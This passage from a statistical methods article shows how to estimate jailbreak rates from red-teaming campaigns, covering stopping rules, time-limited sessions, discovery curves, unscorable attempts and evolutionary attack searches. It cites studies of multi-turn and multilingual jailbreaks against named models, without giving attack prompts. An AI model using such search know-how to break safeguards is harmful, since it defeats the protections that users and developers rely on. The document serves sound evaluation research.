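Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, used a similar rule to measure how often models answer ordinary questions correctly. For large and proprietary models, they sampled three answers to each question. If all three were wrong, they continued until the first correct answer or the twentieth attempt. They then divided the number of correct answers by the total and showed that this is the maximum likelihood estimate, but such estimates can be biased.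 For a question that the model gets right 80% of the time, the estimates average 80.2%. For one that it gets right 1% of the time, they average 2.6%. Yang and colleagues accepted a slight loss of accuracy in exchange for fewer queries, which was reasonable because their models usually answered correctly, but the same rule would be a poor way to measure rare jailbreaks.

### Waiting for more than one success

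If the loop continues until success number $k$, then $k/T$ is too high by a factor of about $k/(k-1)$ for rare jailbreaks. The factor is 2 when $k=2$ and 1.11 when $k=10$. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that a small change makes the estimate unbiased:

$$\hat p=\frac{k-1}{T-1}.$$

The last attempt is always a success, so the other $T-1$ attempts contain $k-1$ successes, and every order of them is equally likely. Given $T$, the chance that the first attempt succeeded is therefore $(k-1)/(T-1)$. Averaged over all values of $T$, this chance must equal the overall chance that the first attempt succeeds, which is $p$.

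Haldane's estimator needs at least two successes. With $k=1$, the average of any estimator $g(T)$ is $p\sum_t g(t)(1-p)^{t-1}$. This equals $p$ for every $p$ only if $g(1)=1$ and all the other values are zero. The only unbiased estimate is therefore 100% if the first attempt succeeds and 0% otherwise, no matter how many more attempts the first jailbreak takes.

A loop that stops at its first success is more useful for estimating the logarithm of $p$, as in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020). The estimate

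$$-\left(1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac{1}{T-1}\right)$$

averages exactly $\ln p$. A loop that needs 7,000 attempts gives $-9.43$, which corresponds to a rate of 0.8 in 10,000. For rare jailbreaks the standard deviation is about 1.3 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 3.6, so a single loop gives only the order of magnitude. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) extends the method to two or more successes.

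Haldane's *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945) considers a researcher who counts 1,000 blood cells. If 20% are of one type, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, which is more precision than many purposes need. If 1% are of another type, the standard error is 0.31 points, and the result is compatible with a true share of 2%. Counting instead until about 100 cells of the chosen type have appeared gives a standard error of about 10% of the rate, whether the type is common or rare.

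Mendo (2010), in *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling*, points out that no sample size chosen in advance can guarantee this, because the size needed depends on the unknown $p$. Mendo shows that stopping after 75 successes is enough to keep the average ratio between the estimate and the true rate (the larger divided by the smaller) below 1.1 for any $p$. The review *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) describes related results that guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the estimate is within a chosen factor of $p$.

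Waiting for more successes takes more attempts. At a jailbreak rate of 1 in 10,000, reaching 75 successes takes 750,000 attempts on average. Reaching ten takes 100,000 and leaves a typical error of about 35%. That is practical for a few important requests, but an attacker who already has an answer has no reason to continue until the tenth success.

### Easy and hard requests in the same total

For a single request, testers can remove most of the bias by running many loops and dividing the total successes by the total attempts. A thousand loops that each stop at the first success are equivalent to one loop that stops at the thousandth success, for which $k/T$ is only about 0.1% too high. If each loop attacks a different request, however, the same calculation makes the estimate too low.

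Suppose half the requests have a jailbreak rate of 10% and half have a rate of 0.1%, so the average rate is 5.05%. Without a cap on attempts, an easy request takes 10 attempts on average and a hard one takes 1,000. One easy and one hard request together produce two successes in about 1,010 attempts, so the pooled rate approaches 0.20%, about 1/25 of the average rate.

The expected number of successes on request $i$ is $p_i$ times the expected number of attempts, $a_i$. The pooled rate therefore tends to

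$$\frac{\sum_i a_i\,p_i}{\sum_i a_i},\qquad a_i=\frac{1-(1-p_i)^M}{p_i}$$

for a cap of $M$. This is an average of the rates in which each request counts in proportion to the attempts it used, and the hard requests use most of them. A lower cap makes the numbers of attempts more equal and so reduces the error.

Averaging each request's own rate (its successes divided by its attempts) doesn't help, because lucky early successes push that average up. The table shows what testers would report if they tested very many requests of these two kinds.

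| Cap on attempts | Requests broken | Pooled rate | Average of the requests' own rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.05% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 33% | 4.0% | 11.9% |
| 100 | 55% | 1.0% | 13.0% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.25% | 13.1% |
| None | 100% | 0.20% | 13.1% |

With a cap of 100, two analysts with the same record could report 1% and 13%, neither of which is close to 5.05%. Testing more requests would make each analyst more confident without correcting either estimate.

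The cap also affects the number of queries per jailbreak. In this example, the attack needs 25 attempts per jailbreak with a cap of 10 and 96 with a cap of 100, although the attack and the model are the same. A low cap therefore makes an attack look more efficient. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing all attacks on their first 10 queries. *Break Me If You Can* counted each rival attack's queries according to its original protocol, so some of the differences it reports could come from different caps.

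If the record shows which requests broke on the first attempt, their share of all requests still gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate. That share averages 5.05% under any cap. The estimate is noisy, and in a loop that learns from earlier replies it describes only the first attempt.

A loop that stops at the first success also distributes its attempts badly for estimating $p$. Medin, Murray-Bruce and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Binomial and Negative Binomial*, studied the same problem in imaging, where each pixel has its own probability of registering a photon. For a fixed total number of attempts, the average squared error is smallest when each request gets attempts in proportion to $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, where $p_i$ is its success probability. In the example, each easy request should get about 9.5 times as many attempts as each hard one, but an uncapped loop gives it a hundredth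 as many. Testers who care about relative error should give each hard request more attempts than each easy one, but about 10 times as many instead of 100.

### One jailbreak in 200,000 attempts

Suppose a campaign reports one jailbreak in 200,000 attempts. The pooled rate is 0.5 per 100,000, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval depends on why the campaign ended. That upper end is the rate at which a result at least as favourable to the model would have a probability of 2.5%. (The rule of three uses 5% because it sets only an upper limit.)

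If the testers fixed the number of attempts, the results at least as favourable are one jailbreak or none. Write $\lambda$ for the expected number of jailbreaks, $200{,}000\,p$. Then

$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)=0.025,$$

which gives $\lambda=5.57$ and an upper limit of 2.8 per 100,000.

If the campaign ended because it found a jailbreak, the results at least as favourable are those in which the first success took 200,000 attempts or more. That requires 199,999 failures in a row, so

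$$e^{-\lambda}=0.025,$$

which gives $\lambda=3.69$ and an upper limit of 1.8 per 100,000. A clean campaign of the same length has the same limit, because the final attempt of a loop that stops at a success tells the testers nothing new. The lower end of the interval is 0.013 per 100,000 under both rules. (A Bayesian analysis would give the same answer under both rules.)

Participants in the bounty on Anthropic's production classifiers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues don't state what ended the bounty. The upper limit on the rate is 2.8 per 100,000 queries if it ended after a fixed number of queries, or 1.9 if it ended at the first success. The difference shrinks quickly with more successes. With ten jailbreaks, the limit for a fixed number of queries is 8% higher than the limit for a campaign that ended on the tenth.

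Reliability engineers have long used both calculations. In a life test, they run components and record failures, stopping after a set number of hours (a time-ended test) or a set number of failures (a failure-ended test). If failures occur at a constant rate, hours correspond to attempts and failures to jailbreaks. *Two Sided Confidence Intervals for an Exponential Parameter* (Fairbanks, 1978), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, expresses the limits through the chi-square distribution. After $r$ failures, the upper limit on the failure rate uses $2r+2$ degrees of freedom in a time-ended test and $2r$ in a failure-ended one. With $r=1$, the upper limits are 5.57 and 3.69, respectively, divided by the total time.

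Fairbanks also considers tests that end at a set number of failures or a time limit, whichever comes first, as an attack loop with a cap does. Fairbanks proves that the engineer can use the formula for whichever event ended the test and still have at least 95% confidence. For a loop that stops at the first jailbreak, the upper limit is therefore $3.69/t$ if the jailbreak came on attempt $t$, and $3.69/M$ if the loop reached its cap of $M$.

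The statistician Benjamin Epstein had earlier proposed almost the same intervals, but with the equivalent of the rule of three for tests without failures. Fairbanks showed that this can reduce the confidence below 95%. For a loop that stops at its first jailbreak, the confidence can fall to 92.5%, because the analyst allows a 5% error when the loop finds nothing and another 2.5% when it succeeds very early. Testers who plan to report a two-sided interval after a success should therefore use 3.69 instead of 3 when the loop finds nothing.

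### Discovery curves

These formulas assume a constant rate, which is rarely true across many requests or for attacks that adapt. A discovery curve shows the share of requests attackers break within $s$ attempts, for every $s$ up to the cap, and doesn't need this assumption. If testers make the same fixed number of attempts on every request, as Biroli did, they can calculate both this curve and the average jailbreak rate. If they stop at the first success, they can still calculate the curve, but they can't convert the curve's later points into an average rate without further assumptions.

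Talokar and colleagues estimated such curves for AI agents. They used 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set, each in four wordings, for a total of 176 requests. The wordings varied in how detailed they were and whether they named the tools to use. An attempt here is one strategy, a planned conversation of up to ten turns. It succeeds only if a judge model classifies every stage of the plan as completed by the agent.

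They used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Medical researchers often use it for studies that end while some patients are still alive. These patients are "censored", meaning that researchers know only that they survived at least that long. A request that survives all ten strategies is censored in the same way, since the eleventh might have broken it. If $n_j$ requests are still unbroken and under test at strategy $j$, and $d_j$ of them break, the estimated share still unbroken after $s$ strategies is

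$$\widehat{S}(s)=\prod_{j=1}^{s}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right),$$

and the discovery curve is $1-\widehat{S}(s)$.

Suppose testers start with 100 requests and 20 break on the first strategy. A budget cut then forces them to drop 40 of the other 80 at random. Of the 40 left, 10 break on the second strategy. The estimated unbroken share is $0.8\times0.75=60\%$, so an estimated 40% of requests break within two strategies. Counting the dropped requests as unbroken would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 50%. The estimator is correct only if the dropped requests are as hard to break, on average, as the ones kept. If the testers had dropped the requests that looked hopeless, the estimated share that breaks would be too high.

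In *Helpful to a Fault*, every request stayed in the test until it produced a jailbreak or reached the cap, so $n_{j+1}=n_j-d_j$ and the product simplifies to the share of requests that have not yet produced a jailbreak. Kaplan-Meier would be needed if some loops had ended early for other reasons, such as a spending limit.

In English, the attack broke about 85% of the requests on Qwen3-Next within ten strategies, 68% on DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% on Gemini 3 Flash, 44% on GPT-5.1 and 29% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranking was the same for smaller numbers of strategies, so the cap didn't determine which model looked safer, unlike in the test with 10,000 samples per request, where Llama and Qwen swapped ranks.

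Talokar and colleagues summarize each curve by the sum of its heights from the first strategy to the tenth, which they call the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. A model that breaks on half the requests at the first strategy and on no more afterwards scores 5, while one that breaks on half the requests, all at the tenth strategy, scores 0.5. The measure separates models with similar final shares, but it rises with the cap, so it can't be compared between studies with different caps.

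The success rate per strategy depends on when the successes came as well as on the final share. GPT-5.1's 44% would mean a pooled rate of 7.4% if every success had come on the first strategy, and 4.4% if every success had come on the tenth. For Qwen3-Next, the same two cases give 37% and 8.5%.

### What the curves assume

The confidence intervals are calculated as if the 176 requests were independent, but the requests are 44 tasks, each worded four ways. For GPT-5.1, assuming independence gives a margin of about 7 percentage points either way at the end of the curve. If all four wordings of a task always had the same outcome, there would in effect be only 44 requests, and the margin would be about 15 points. The correct margin is probably between these two, so small differences between models are less certain than the intervals indicate.

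A discovery curve also depends on the attacker. In a test on Qwen3-Next with up to five strategies per request, Talokar and colleagues replaced the models that carried out and judged the attack with a weaker one. This hardly changed the agent's average score for completing harmful tasks, but the score fell from about 70% to 59% when they also used a weaker model to write the strategies. Mostly hard requests are left by the time a curve flattens, so the flattening doesn't show that the remaining strategies are worse.

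In a loop that stops early, a false positive from the judge is harder to recover from than a missed success, because it ends the loop before anyone learns whether a later attempt would have worked. After a miss, the loop continues and may succeed again. Human checks suggest that false positives were a small problem in *Helpful to a Fault*, since 99% of the stages that the judge marked as complete really were. Tan and colleagues used one judge to stop the search and others to score the result. A loop could therefore stop on a reply that the final judges rejected, and the request would count as unbroken even though part of its budget was unused.

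Talokar and colleagues also used the order of the successes to estimate how language changes the hazard, which is the chance that the next strategy breaks a request that has resisted so far. Their model compares each task only with itself in other languages, so a different mix of easy and hard tasks can't produce the result. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English (95% confidence interval). For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times the hazard in English. The hazard in Telugu was lower mainly because the agent used its tools badly and failed to complete the task, so it probably doesn't mean better safety.

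They then counted a request as broken if it broke in any of seven languages, which raised GPT-5.1's share of broken requests from 44% in English to 77%. They present the 77% as the risk from an attacker who can switch languages. But the combined figure allows up to 70 conversations per request instead of ten, and some of the increase would probably have occurred with 70 conversations in English. Running the English attack with a cap of 70 would separate the effect of the languages from the effect of the extra attempts.

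## Test sessions with a limit on time or computing

A session with a deadline often ends in the middle of an attempt, whereas an attack loop that stops at its first jailbreak always completes its last attempt. If jailbreaks take longer than refusals, the deadline cuts off a larger share of jailbreaks than of refusals, and the pooled jailbreak rate among finished attempts is too low. If jailbreaks are quicker, the rate can be too high. The same can happen when the limit is a sum of money or a number of tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for). In these sessions, the results affect how many attempts fit into the budget, whereas the size of the week-long campaigns discussed earlier varied for reasons unrelated to the results.

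### How long successes and failures take

A single prompt usually takes longer to run when it succeeds than when it fails. Models generate replies one token at a time, so a detailed answer that fills a page takes much longer than a refusal of a sentence or two.

For conversations, the difference often goes the other way, with failures taking longer than successes, because attackers stop once they succeed and otherwise keep trying. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes 7,525 automated conversations that used Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Each conversation was limited to eight turns. Every failure used all eight, while successes took 3.3 on average. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a similar pattern among people using Crucible, a website with 30 challenges in attacking AI models. They spent a median of 22 minutes on challenges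 they solved and 42 minutes on those they didn't.

Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, which can hide the extra work that a success needs. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that the failed runs of three AI coding agents were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) also found longer failed runs for every agent it covered. But when it compared different agents on the same task, those that succeeded took about 10% more steps than those that failed. Red-teamers who draw a new request for each attempt should compare the durations of successes and failures across all requests, because the deadline can cut off an attempt at any of them. If a whole session is about one request, they need the durations for that request.

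### One-hour sessions

Suppose each attempt is a whole conversation, which takes 3 minutes if the model refuses and 30 minutes in the rare case that the jailbreak succeeds. Testers run many one-hour sessions, discard any attempt still in progress when the hour ends, and pool the completed attempts from all sessions.

A session without a jailbreak contains 20 attempts, which start at minutes 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 57. A jailbreak can finish within the hour only if it starts by minute 30, and only 11 of the 20 starting points are that early. The testers therefore record about $11p$ jailbreaks per session instead of $20p$, while the average number of finished attempts stays close to 20. The pooled rate is about

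$$\frac{11p}{20}=0.55\,p,$$

which is 45% too low. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 sessions yield about 11 jailbreaks in nearly 20,000 finished attempts. Running a million sessions would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

Longer sessions reduce the error. In two hours, 31 of 40 starting points leave enough time, and the pooled rate is about 22% too low. In eight hours, 151 of 160 do, and the shortfall is about 6%. When jailbreaks are rare, the relative shortfall is approximately

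$$\frac{s-r}{t},$$

where $s$ is the duration of a jailbreak, $r$ that of a refusal and $t$ that of the session.

The bias depends on the length of each session, even in a huge campaign. An automated campaign that runs 1,000 attack processes in parallel for one hour has the bias of a one-hour session, although it uses 1,000 hours of computing. AI developers meet the same problem when they train models on text that the models generate. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, explains that short outputs finish first and dominate the early training batches. The developers can discard some of the early short outputs and limit how many outputs from each dataset the system generates at once. These steps are enough to balance training data, but they would not give an unbiased jailbreak rate.

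### Why each session can be right and the total wrong

Glynn and Heidelberger (1990), in *Bias Properties of Budget Constrained Simulations*, studied computer simulations that stop after a set amount of computing time. Pathak (1976) had addressed a similar problem in *Unbiased Estimation in Fixed Cost Sequential Sampling Schemes*, which gives unbiased estimators for surveys that stop at a set total cost when the cost of each unit is unknown in advance.

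Let $X$ be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $\tau$ be its duration. The number of attempts finished by time $t$, written $N(t)$, is random. Let $\bar X$ be the session's own rate, which is its finished successes divided by its finished attempts, or zero if no attempt finished. If the attempts are independent and come from the same source, then

$$E[\bar X]=E[X;\,\tau\le t].$$

The right-hand side is the average result of a single attempt when attempts that take longer than $t$ count as zero. To see why the equation holds, take all sessions with exactly $k \ge 1$ finished attempts. Every order of those attempts is equally likely, so the session's rate has the same average as the result of its first attempt. Combining all values of $k$ gives the average result of the first attempt, counted as zero if it doesn't finish in time.

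In the example, every attempt takes less than an hour, so the average of the per-session rates is exactly $p$. A jailbreak takes as long as ten refusals, so a session that finishes one has only 11 finished attempts and a rate of $1/11$. About $11p$ of all sessions finish a jailbreak, which gives an average of about $11p\times\frac{1}{11}=p$.

Pooling, which divides total successes by total attempts, biases the estimate here because it weights each session by its number of finished attempts. Sessions with a jailbreak have 11 finished attempts and the others usually have 20, so the sessions with jailbreaks count for too little. Pooling is the better method when campaign size is unrelated to the results.

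If some attempts take longer than the session length $t$, the average session rate is too low by $E[X;\,\tau>t]$, the part of the jailbreak rate that comes from those attempts. This error is usually tiny in a single long session. Glynn and Heidelberger showed that it shrinks faster than $1/t$, and exponentially fast if very long attempts are rare enough. The error in the pooled rate of many sessions generally shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$.

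### Finishing the last attempt

*Analysis of Parallel Replicated Simulations Under a Completion Time Constraint* (1991) examines the case of many parallel sessions. The simplest remedy is to start no new attempts after the deadline but let those in progress finish. The pooled rate then approaches $p$ as the number of sessions grows.

The reason is Wald's equation, named after the mathematician Abraham Wald. Let $M$ be the number of attempts that a session starts before the deadline. If they all finish, then

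$$E[X_1+X_2+\cdots+X_M]=p\,E[M].$$

Whether the testers start attempt $j$ depends only on how long the earlier attempts took. Each attempt they start therefore has probability $p$ of success, so the average number of successes is $p$ times the average number of attempts. This equation fails for $N(t)$, because whether attempt $j$ finishes in time depends on its own duration, which is related to its result. In the example, all 20 starting points can now produce a jailbreak that counts, so the testers record $20p$ successes in about 20 attempts.

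Finishing the last attempt makes the average of the sessions' own rates worse, however. A jailbreak that starts after minute 30 now ends its session with between 12 and 20 attempts, and these sessions add their own rates to the average:

$$p\left(11\times\tfrac{1}{11}+\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac{1}{13}+\cdots+\tfrac{1}{20}\right)\approx1.58\,p.$$

So the right calculation depends on what the testers did at the deadline. The table gives the error for rare jailbreaks in the example.

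| Session length | Discard unfinished attempts, pool | Discard, average the session rates | Finish them, pool | Finish, average the session rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | −45% | 0 | 0 | +58% |
| 2 hours | −22% | 0 | 0 | +25% |
| 8 hours | −6% | 0 | 0 | +6% |

Testers who can't run past the deadline should average the session rates, provided that every attempt fits into a session. If they can run over, they should finish the attempts in progress and pool the results from all sessions. This adds little time, even with many sessions. If attempt durations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 3 minutes, the longest of 1,000 overruns averages about 22 minutes, and this average grows only with the logarithm of the number of sessions.

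A third method works even when some attempts are longer than a session. At the deadline, testers complete the attempt in progress only if it is the session's first. Glynn and Heidelberger proved that the average of the session rates is then unbiased, because the result of the first attempt always counts. With 15-minute sessions in the example, no jailbreak could finish in time, so discarding all unfinished attempts would always give a rate of zero. Under their rule, a session overruns only if its first attempt is a jailbreak, which happens with probability $p$. That session has a rate of 100%, and all the others have a rate of zero. The estimate is noisy because jailbreaks that start later in a session are discarded.

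Testers can save more time by allowing this overrun in only some of the sessions and using those to estimate what the others missed. They have to choose these sessions in advance, because using the first overrunning attempts to finish would favour short attempts and bring the bias back.

No calculation can fully replace the overruns. Suppose testers never let a session run past an hour, but some attempts take longer. Two models could behave identically in every attempt shorter than an hour and differ only in whether the longer ones succeed. Their records would look the same, so no estimator could give the correct jailbreak rate for both.

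Human testers may also change their behaviour near a deadline. Someone with ten minutes left may choose a quick attack over a long conversation, in which case late attempts don't come from the same distribution as early ones. Letting testers finish an attempt after time runs out gives them less reason to do this, but only if they know from the start that they can.

### When the bias reverses

The attempt in progress at the deadline is more likely to be long than a typical attempt, because long attempts take up more of the session. Murray, Singh and colleagues (2016) call this length bias in *Anytime Monte Carlo*. They show that, once a computation has run for a long time, the chance of interrupting it in a given state is proportional to how often that state occurs multiplied by how long it lasts.

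This gives a simple test for the direction of the error. Let $q$ be the chance that the attempt in progress at the deadline would succeed. For sessions much longer than an attempt, $q$ is about $p$ multiplied by the average duration of successes and divided by the average duration of all attempts. By Wald's equation, finished and unfinished attempts together contain $p\,(E[N]+1)$ successes on average, where $N$ is the number of finished attempts. Removing the unfinished one and dividing by $E[N]$ gives the pooled rate:

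$$p-\frac{q-p}{E[N]}.$$

The pooled rate is too low if successes take longer than failures and too high if they take less time. In the one-hour example, $q$ is about $10p$ and $E[N]$ is about 20, which gives $0.55\,p$ again.

The conversations in *PsychoPass* illustrate the reversal. They succeeded 69.6% of the time and averaged 4.7 turns, so $q$ is only about 49%. If testers ran such conversations in 80-turn sessions and discarded any conversation left unfinished, about 17 would finish per session, and the pooled rate would be about 71%.

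Since $q$ can't be negative, the pooled rate can exceed $p$ by at most a fraction $1/E[N]$ of $p$, or 5% when sessions average 20 finished attempts. But it can fall as low as zero, as it does when jailbreaks take 30 minutes and sessions last 15. Testers who don't know which outcome takes longer have more reason to worry about an underestimate than an overestimate.

A time limit also biases the estimated rate less when successes are common than when they are rare. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes 20 people who attacked a model for 45 minutes each. They made 82 attempts, about four per person, and 52 succeeded. Each attempt lasted between 1 and 26 turns. If successes took 1.5 times as long as failures and the deadline removed any attempt in progress, the pooled rate would be only about 2 percentage points too low, even with so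 few attempts per session.

### Unfinished and unscorable attempts recorded as failures

Some testers record attempts cut off by the deadline as failures. This can lower the pooled rate but never raise it, whether successes or failures take longer, because all of these attempts stay in the denominator while any that would have succeeded are missing from the numerator. In the one-hour example, the rate is still about 45% too low.

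*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal* (2026) classifies a reply that breaks off as harmful compliance if it already contains enough harmful detail. It keeps unclear replies and endlessly repetitive replies in the denominator as separate categories, so that nobody mistakes them for refusals.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a related problem with attempts that the judge can't score, for example because the call returned an error or the provider blocked the reply. They found that PyRIT, a widely used red-teaming tool, records such attempts as failures. Let $u_1$ be the share of successful attempts that are unscorable and $u_0$ the share of failed ones. With a judge that otherwise makes no mistakes, counting unscorable attempts as failures gives a measured rate of

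$$p\,(1-u_1).$$

Leaving them out of the denominator gives

$$\frac{p\,(1-u_1)}{p\,(1-u_1)+(1-p)(1-u_0)},$$

which equals $p$ only if $u_1=u_0$. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and 40% of successes but only 5% of failures are unscorable. The first calculation gives 0.60% and the second 0.63%, so dropping the unscorable attempts hardly helps.

Noumi and colleagues expect $u_1$ to be larger than $u_0$, because replies that trigger a block, or that hedge while partly complying, often come from attacks that were working. This is plausible but unmeasured, and an overloaded server would affect both kinds of attempt equally. They recommend reporting unscorable attempts as a separate outcome.

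A block before any harmful output reaches the user is a failed attack in a test of the whole system, but it is unscorable in a test of the model alone, because testers can't tell how the model would have replied. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes filters before and after the model from refusals that the model writes itself. On one set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, a filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%.

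Reporting a range shows how much the unscorable attempts matter. In the 45-minute sessions, evaluators classified 14 of the 82 attempts as ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if all 14 were failures and 80% if all were successes. For rare jailbreaks, a range calculated this way is too wide to be useful. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of how models respond to harmful requests in English and Somali, the judge model refused to score 34 of 800 replies, or 4.25%. At that rate, a campaign of 10,000 attempts would have 425 without a verdict, while a jailbreak rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce only one success on average. The only good solution is to score the missing attempts some other way, as *SomaliBench Eval* did by labelling all 34 by hand.

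### What counts towards the cost of a finding

Testers who work to a budget often report the cost per jailbreak instead of the rate, and this number depends heavily on which attempts they include. Let $c_s$ be the average cost of a successful attempt and $c_f$ that of a failed one. Each success comes with an average of $(1-p)/p$ failures, so its full cost in a long campaign is

$$c_s+c_f\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

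In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a study of coding agents, the median completed run used 81,510 input tokens and the median failed run used 181,806. If one run in ten succeeded and these medians were averages, each success would take about 1.7 million input tokens including the failures, 21 times as many as the successful run alone. The study calculates its cost figures from completed runs and reports the cost of failures separately, but an attacker's total would include both.

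David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, argue that a cost claim about AI systems that look for security bugs needs a published stopping rule, because otherwise readers can't tell whether it covers one successful run or the whole search. They gave three models the source files for six bugs linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with three attempts per bug. GPT-5.5 found the intended bug in five of its 18 attempts, at a total cost of \$60.87. That is \$3.38 per attempt, \$12.17 per successful attempt and \$30.44 per distinct bug found, since the five successes covered only two of the bugs. Someone who reported only the average cost of a successful run could quote a figure near \$3.38.

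For human testers, the time per hit also depends on which hours are counted. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) reports 93 hits from an attempt to defeat the anonymisation of search data. The testers attacked in two directions and got all their hits from one of them. Each hit took 1.6 hours counting only the productive direction, 2.0 counting both, and 3.0 counting strategy and planning as well.

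The unproductive direction took 31.9 hours with no hits, and the paper lists its hours per hit as "not defined". The search still gives a lower limit on that figure. If hits occur at a constant rate, the rule of three puts the upper limit on that rate at 3 hits per 31.9 hours, so a hit takes at least 10.6 hours on average. This is strong evidence that the direction is less productive than the one with a hit every 1.6 hours.

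The same calculation gives a much weaker result for Kimi K2, another model in the bug experiment, whose 18 attempts cost \$3.50 and found none of the intended bugs. Its minimum cost is about \$1.17 per finding, far below GPT-5.5's \$12.17, so the test can't show that Kimi K2 is the more expensive way to find bugs. Showing that would have required about \$37 of unsuccessful attempts, and more if repeated attempts on the same bug tend to fail together.

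## Searches in which one jailbreak leads to others

Some automated attacks keep the prompts that worked and alter them to make new ones. One success then makes further successes more likely, just as a mutant bacterium produces more mutants when it divides. The share of attempts that succeed can therefore be many times the chance of finding a jailbreak from scratch.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) describes a search of this kind against four models. Quality-diversity methods try to collect many different good solutions instead of a single best one. This search sorted prompts into a grid of 216 cells, based on three features with six levels each, and kept only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. Each attempt was a single prompt, and each round had 30 attempts. The search ran for 30 rounds, or about 900 attempts, on each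 of three models and for 20 rounds on the fourth.

The searches filled 36 of the 216 cells, and the number levelled off around the twentieth round. Each cell keeps its best prompt even if the model refused it, so a filled cell may not contain a jailbreak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with none of the prompts stored for it.

The grid is meant to keep one successful kind of attack from dominating the search. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a search guided by a single harmfulness score can keep selecting the same effective family of attacks. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) says its quality-diversity search aims to map a model's failures, unlike methods that look for the worst one. Neither kind of search draws its prompts at random from a fixed source, so the binomial model doesn't apply to its successes.

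### The search as a bacterial culture

The simplest search that behaves like a bacterial culture starts with a pool of one failing prompt. At each step it picks a prompt at random from the pool, tests a variant of it, and adds the variant to the pool whether or not it works. A variant of a failing prompt works with probability $\mu$, and a variant of a working prompt always works.

| Bacterial culture | Search |
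|---|---|
| Cell | Prompt in the pool |
| Division | One step, which adds a variant |
| Mutation | New kind of success, found from a failing prompt (an independent origin) |
| Dividing mutant | Working prompt that the search reuses |
| Final number of cells, $N$ | Number of steps |
| Number of mutants, $m$ | Number of successes |

With these substitutions, the number of successes after a fixed number of steps has the same distribution as the number of mutants in a culture stopped at a fixed size.

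If $\mu$ is 1 in 10,000 and the search runs for 100,000 steps, it has 10 independent origins on average. The most likely number of successes is about 21, as in a bacterial culture that averages ten mutations, while the mean, $\mu N\ln N$, is about 115.

A tester who divides successes by steps will therefore overestimate $\mu$ about twofold in the most likely case and more than elevenfold on average. The average factor is $\ln N$, so it grows with the length of the search and reaches 16 after 10 million steps. The ratio still correctly describes how often this search succeeded, but someone who starts afresh with a failing prompt should expect a success rate of $\mu$.

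### When variants fail or the search favours successes

In practice, a variant of a working prompt often fails. Let $s$ be the chance that a variant works, and suppose failed variants stay in the pool as ordinary failing prompts. The average number of successes in the example falls from 115 to 68 if $s$ is 90%, and to 20 if $s$ is 50%.

Most searches also pick working prompts more often than failing ones. Let $w$ be how many times as often the search picks a given working prompt as a given failing one. While successes are a small part of the pool, they multiply $ws$ times as fast as the failing prompts do. In the bacterial theory, $r$ is the growth rate of normal cells divided by that of mutants, so here

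$$r=\frac{1}{ws}.$$

The chance that one origin leaves more than $m$ successes falls as $1/m^r$. With $w=1$ and $s=50\%$, $r$ is 2, so very large families are rare. With $w=2$ and variants that always work, $r$ is one half, so the chance falls only as $1/\sqrt m$. *Some mathematical tools for the Lenski experiment* (2013) notes that, in bacteria, faster-growing mutants can only make the heavy tail heavier.

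The published formulas may not apply directly when $r$ is below 1. Kessler and Levine expected resistant cells to grow more slowly than normal ones, so their discussion and figures cover ratios of 1 or more. Their approximation also assumes that mutants remain a small part of the population, which may not hold when mutants grow fast. Keller and Antal cover every ratio, but they stop the culture at a fixed number of normal cells instead of a fixed total. For $w=2$ and $s=1$, their formula gives an average of a million successes by the time the pool has 100,000 failing prompts, which is more than a search with 100,000 steps in total can produce.

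The same growth model can be solved approximately for a fixed total of 100,000 steps:

| | Working prompts picked as often as failing ones | Working prompts picked twice as often |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of origins | 10 | about 10 |
| Median number of successes | about 35 | about 260 |
| Average number of successes | about 115 | about 3,700 |
| Searches in which most of the pool works | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |

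With the twofold preference, successes divided by steps overestimates $\mu$ by a factor of about 26 in the median search and 370 on average. The step limit keeps the average finite, but the average still depends mainly on the few searches in which an early success took over the pool.

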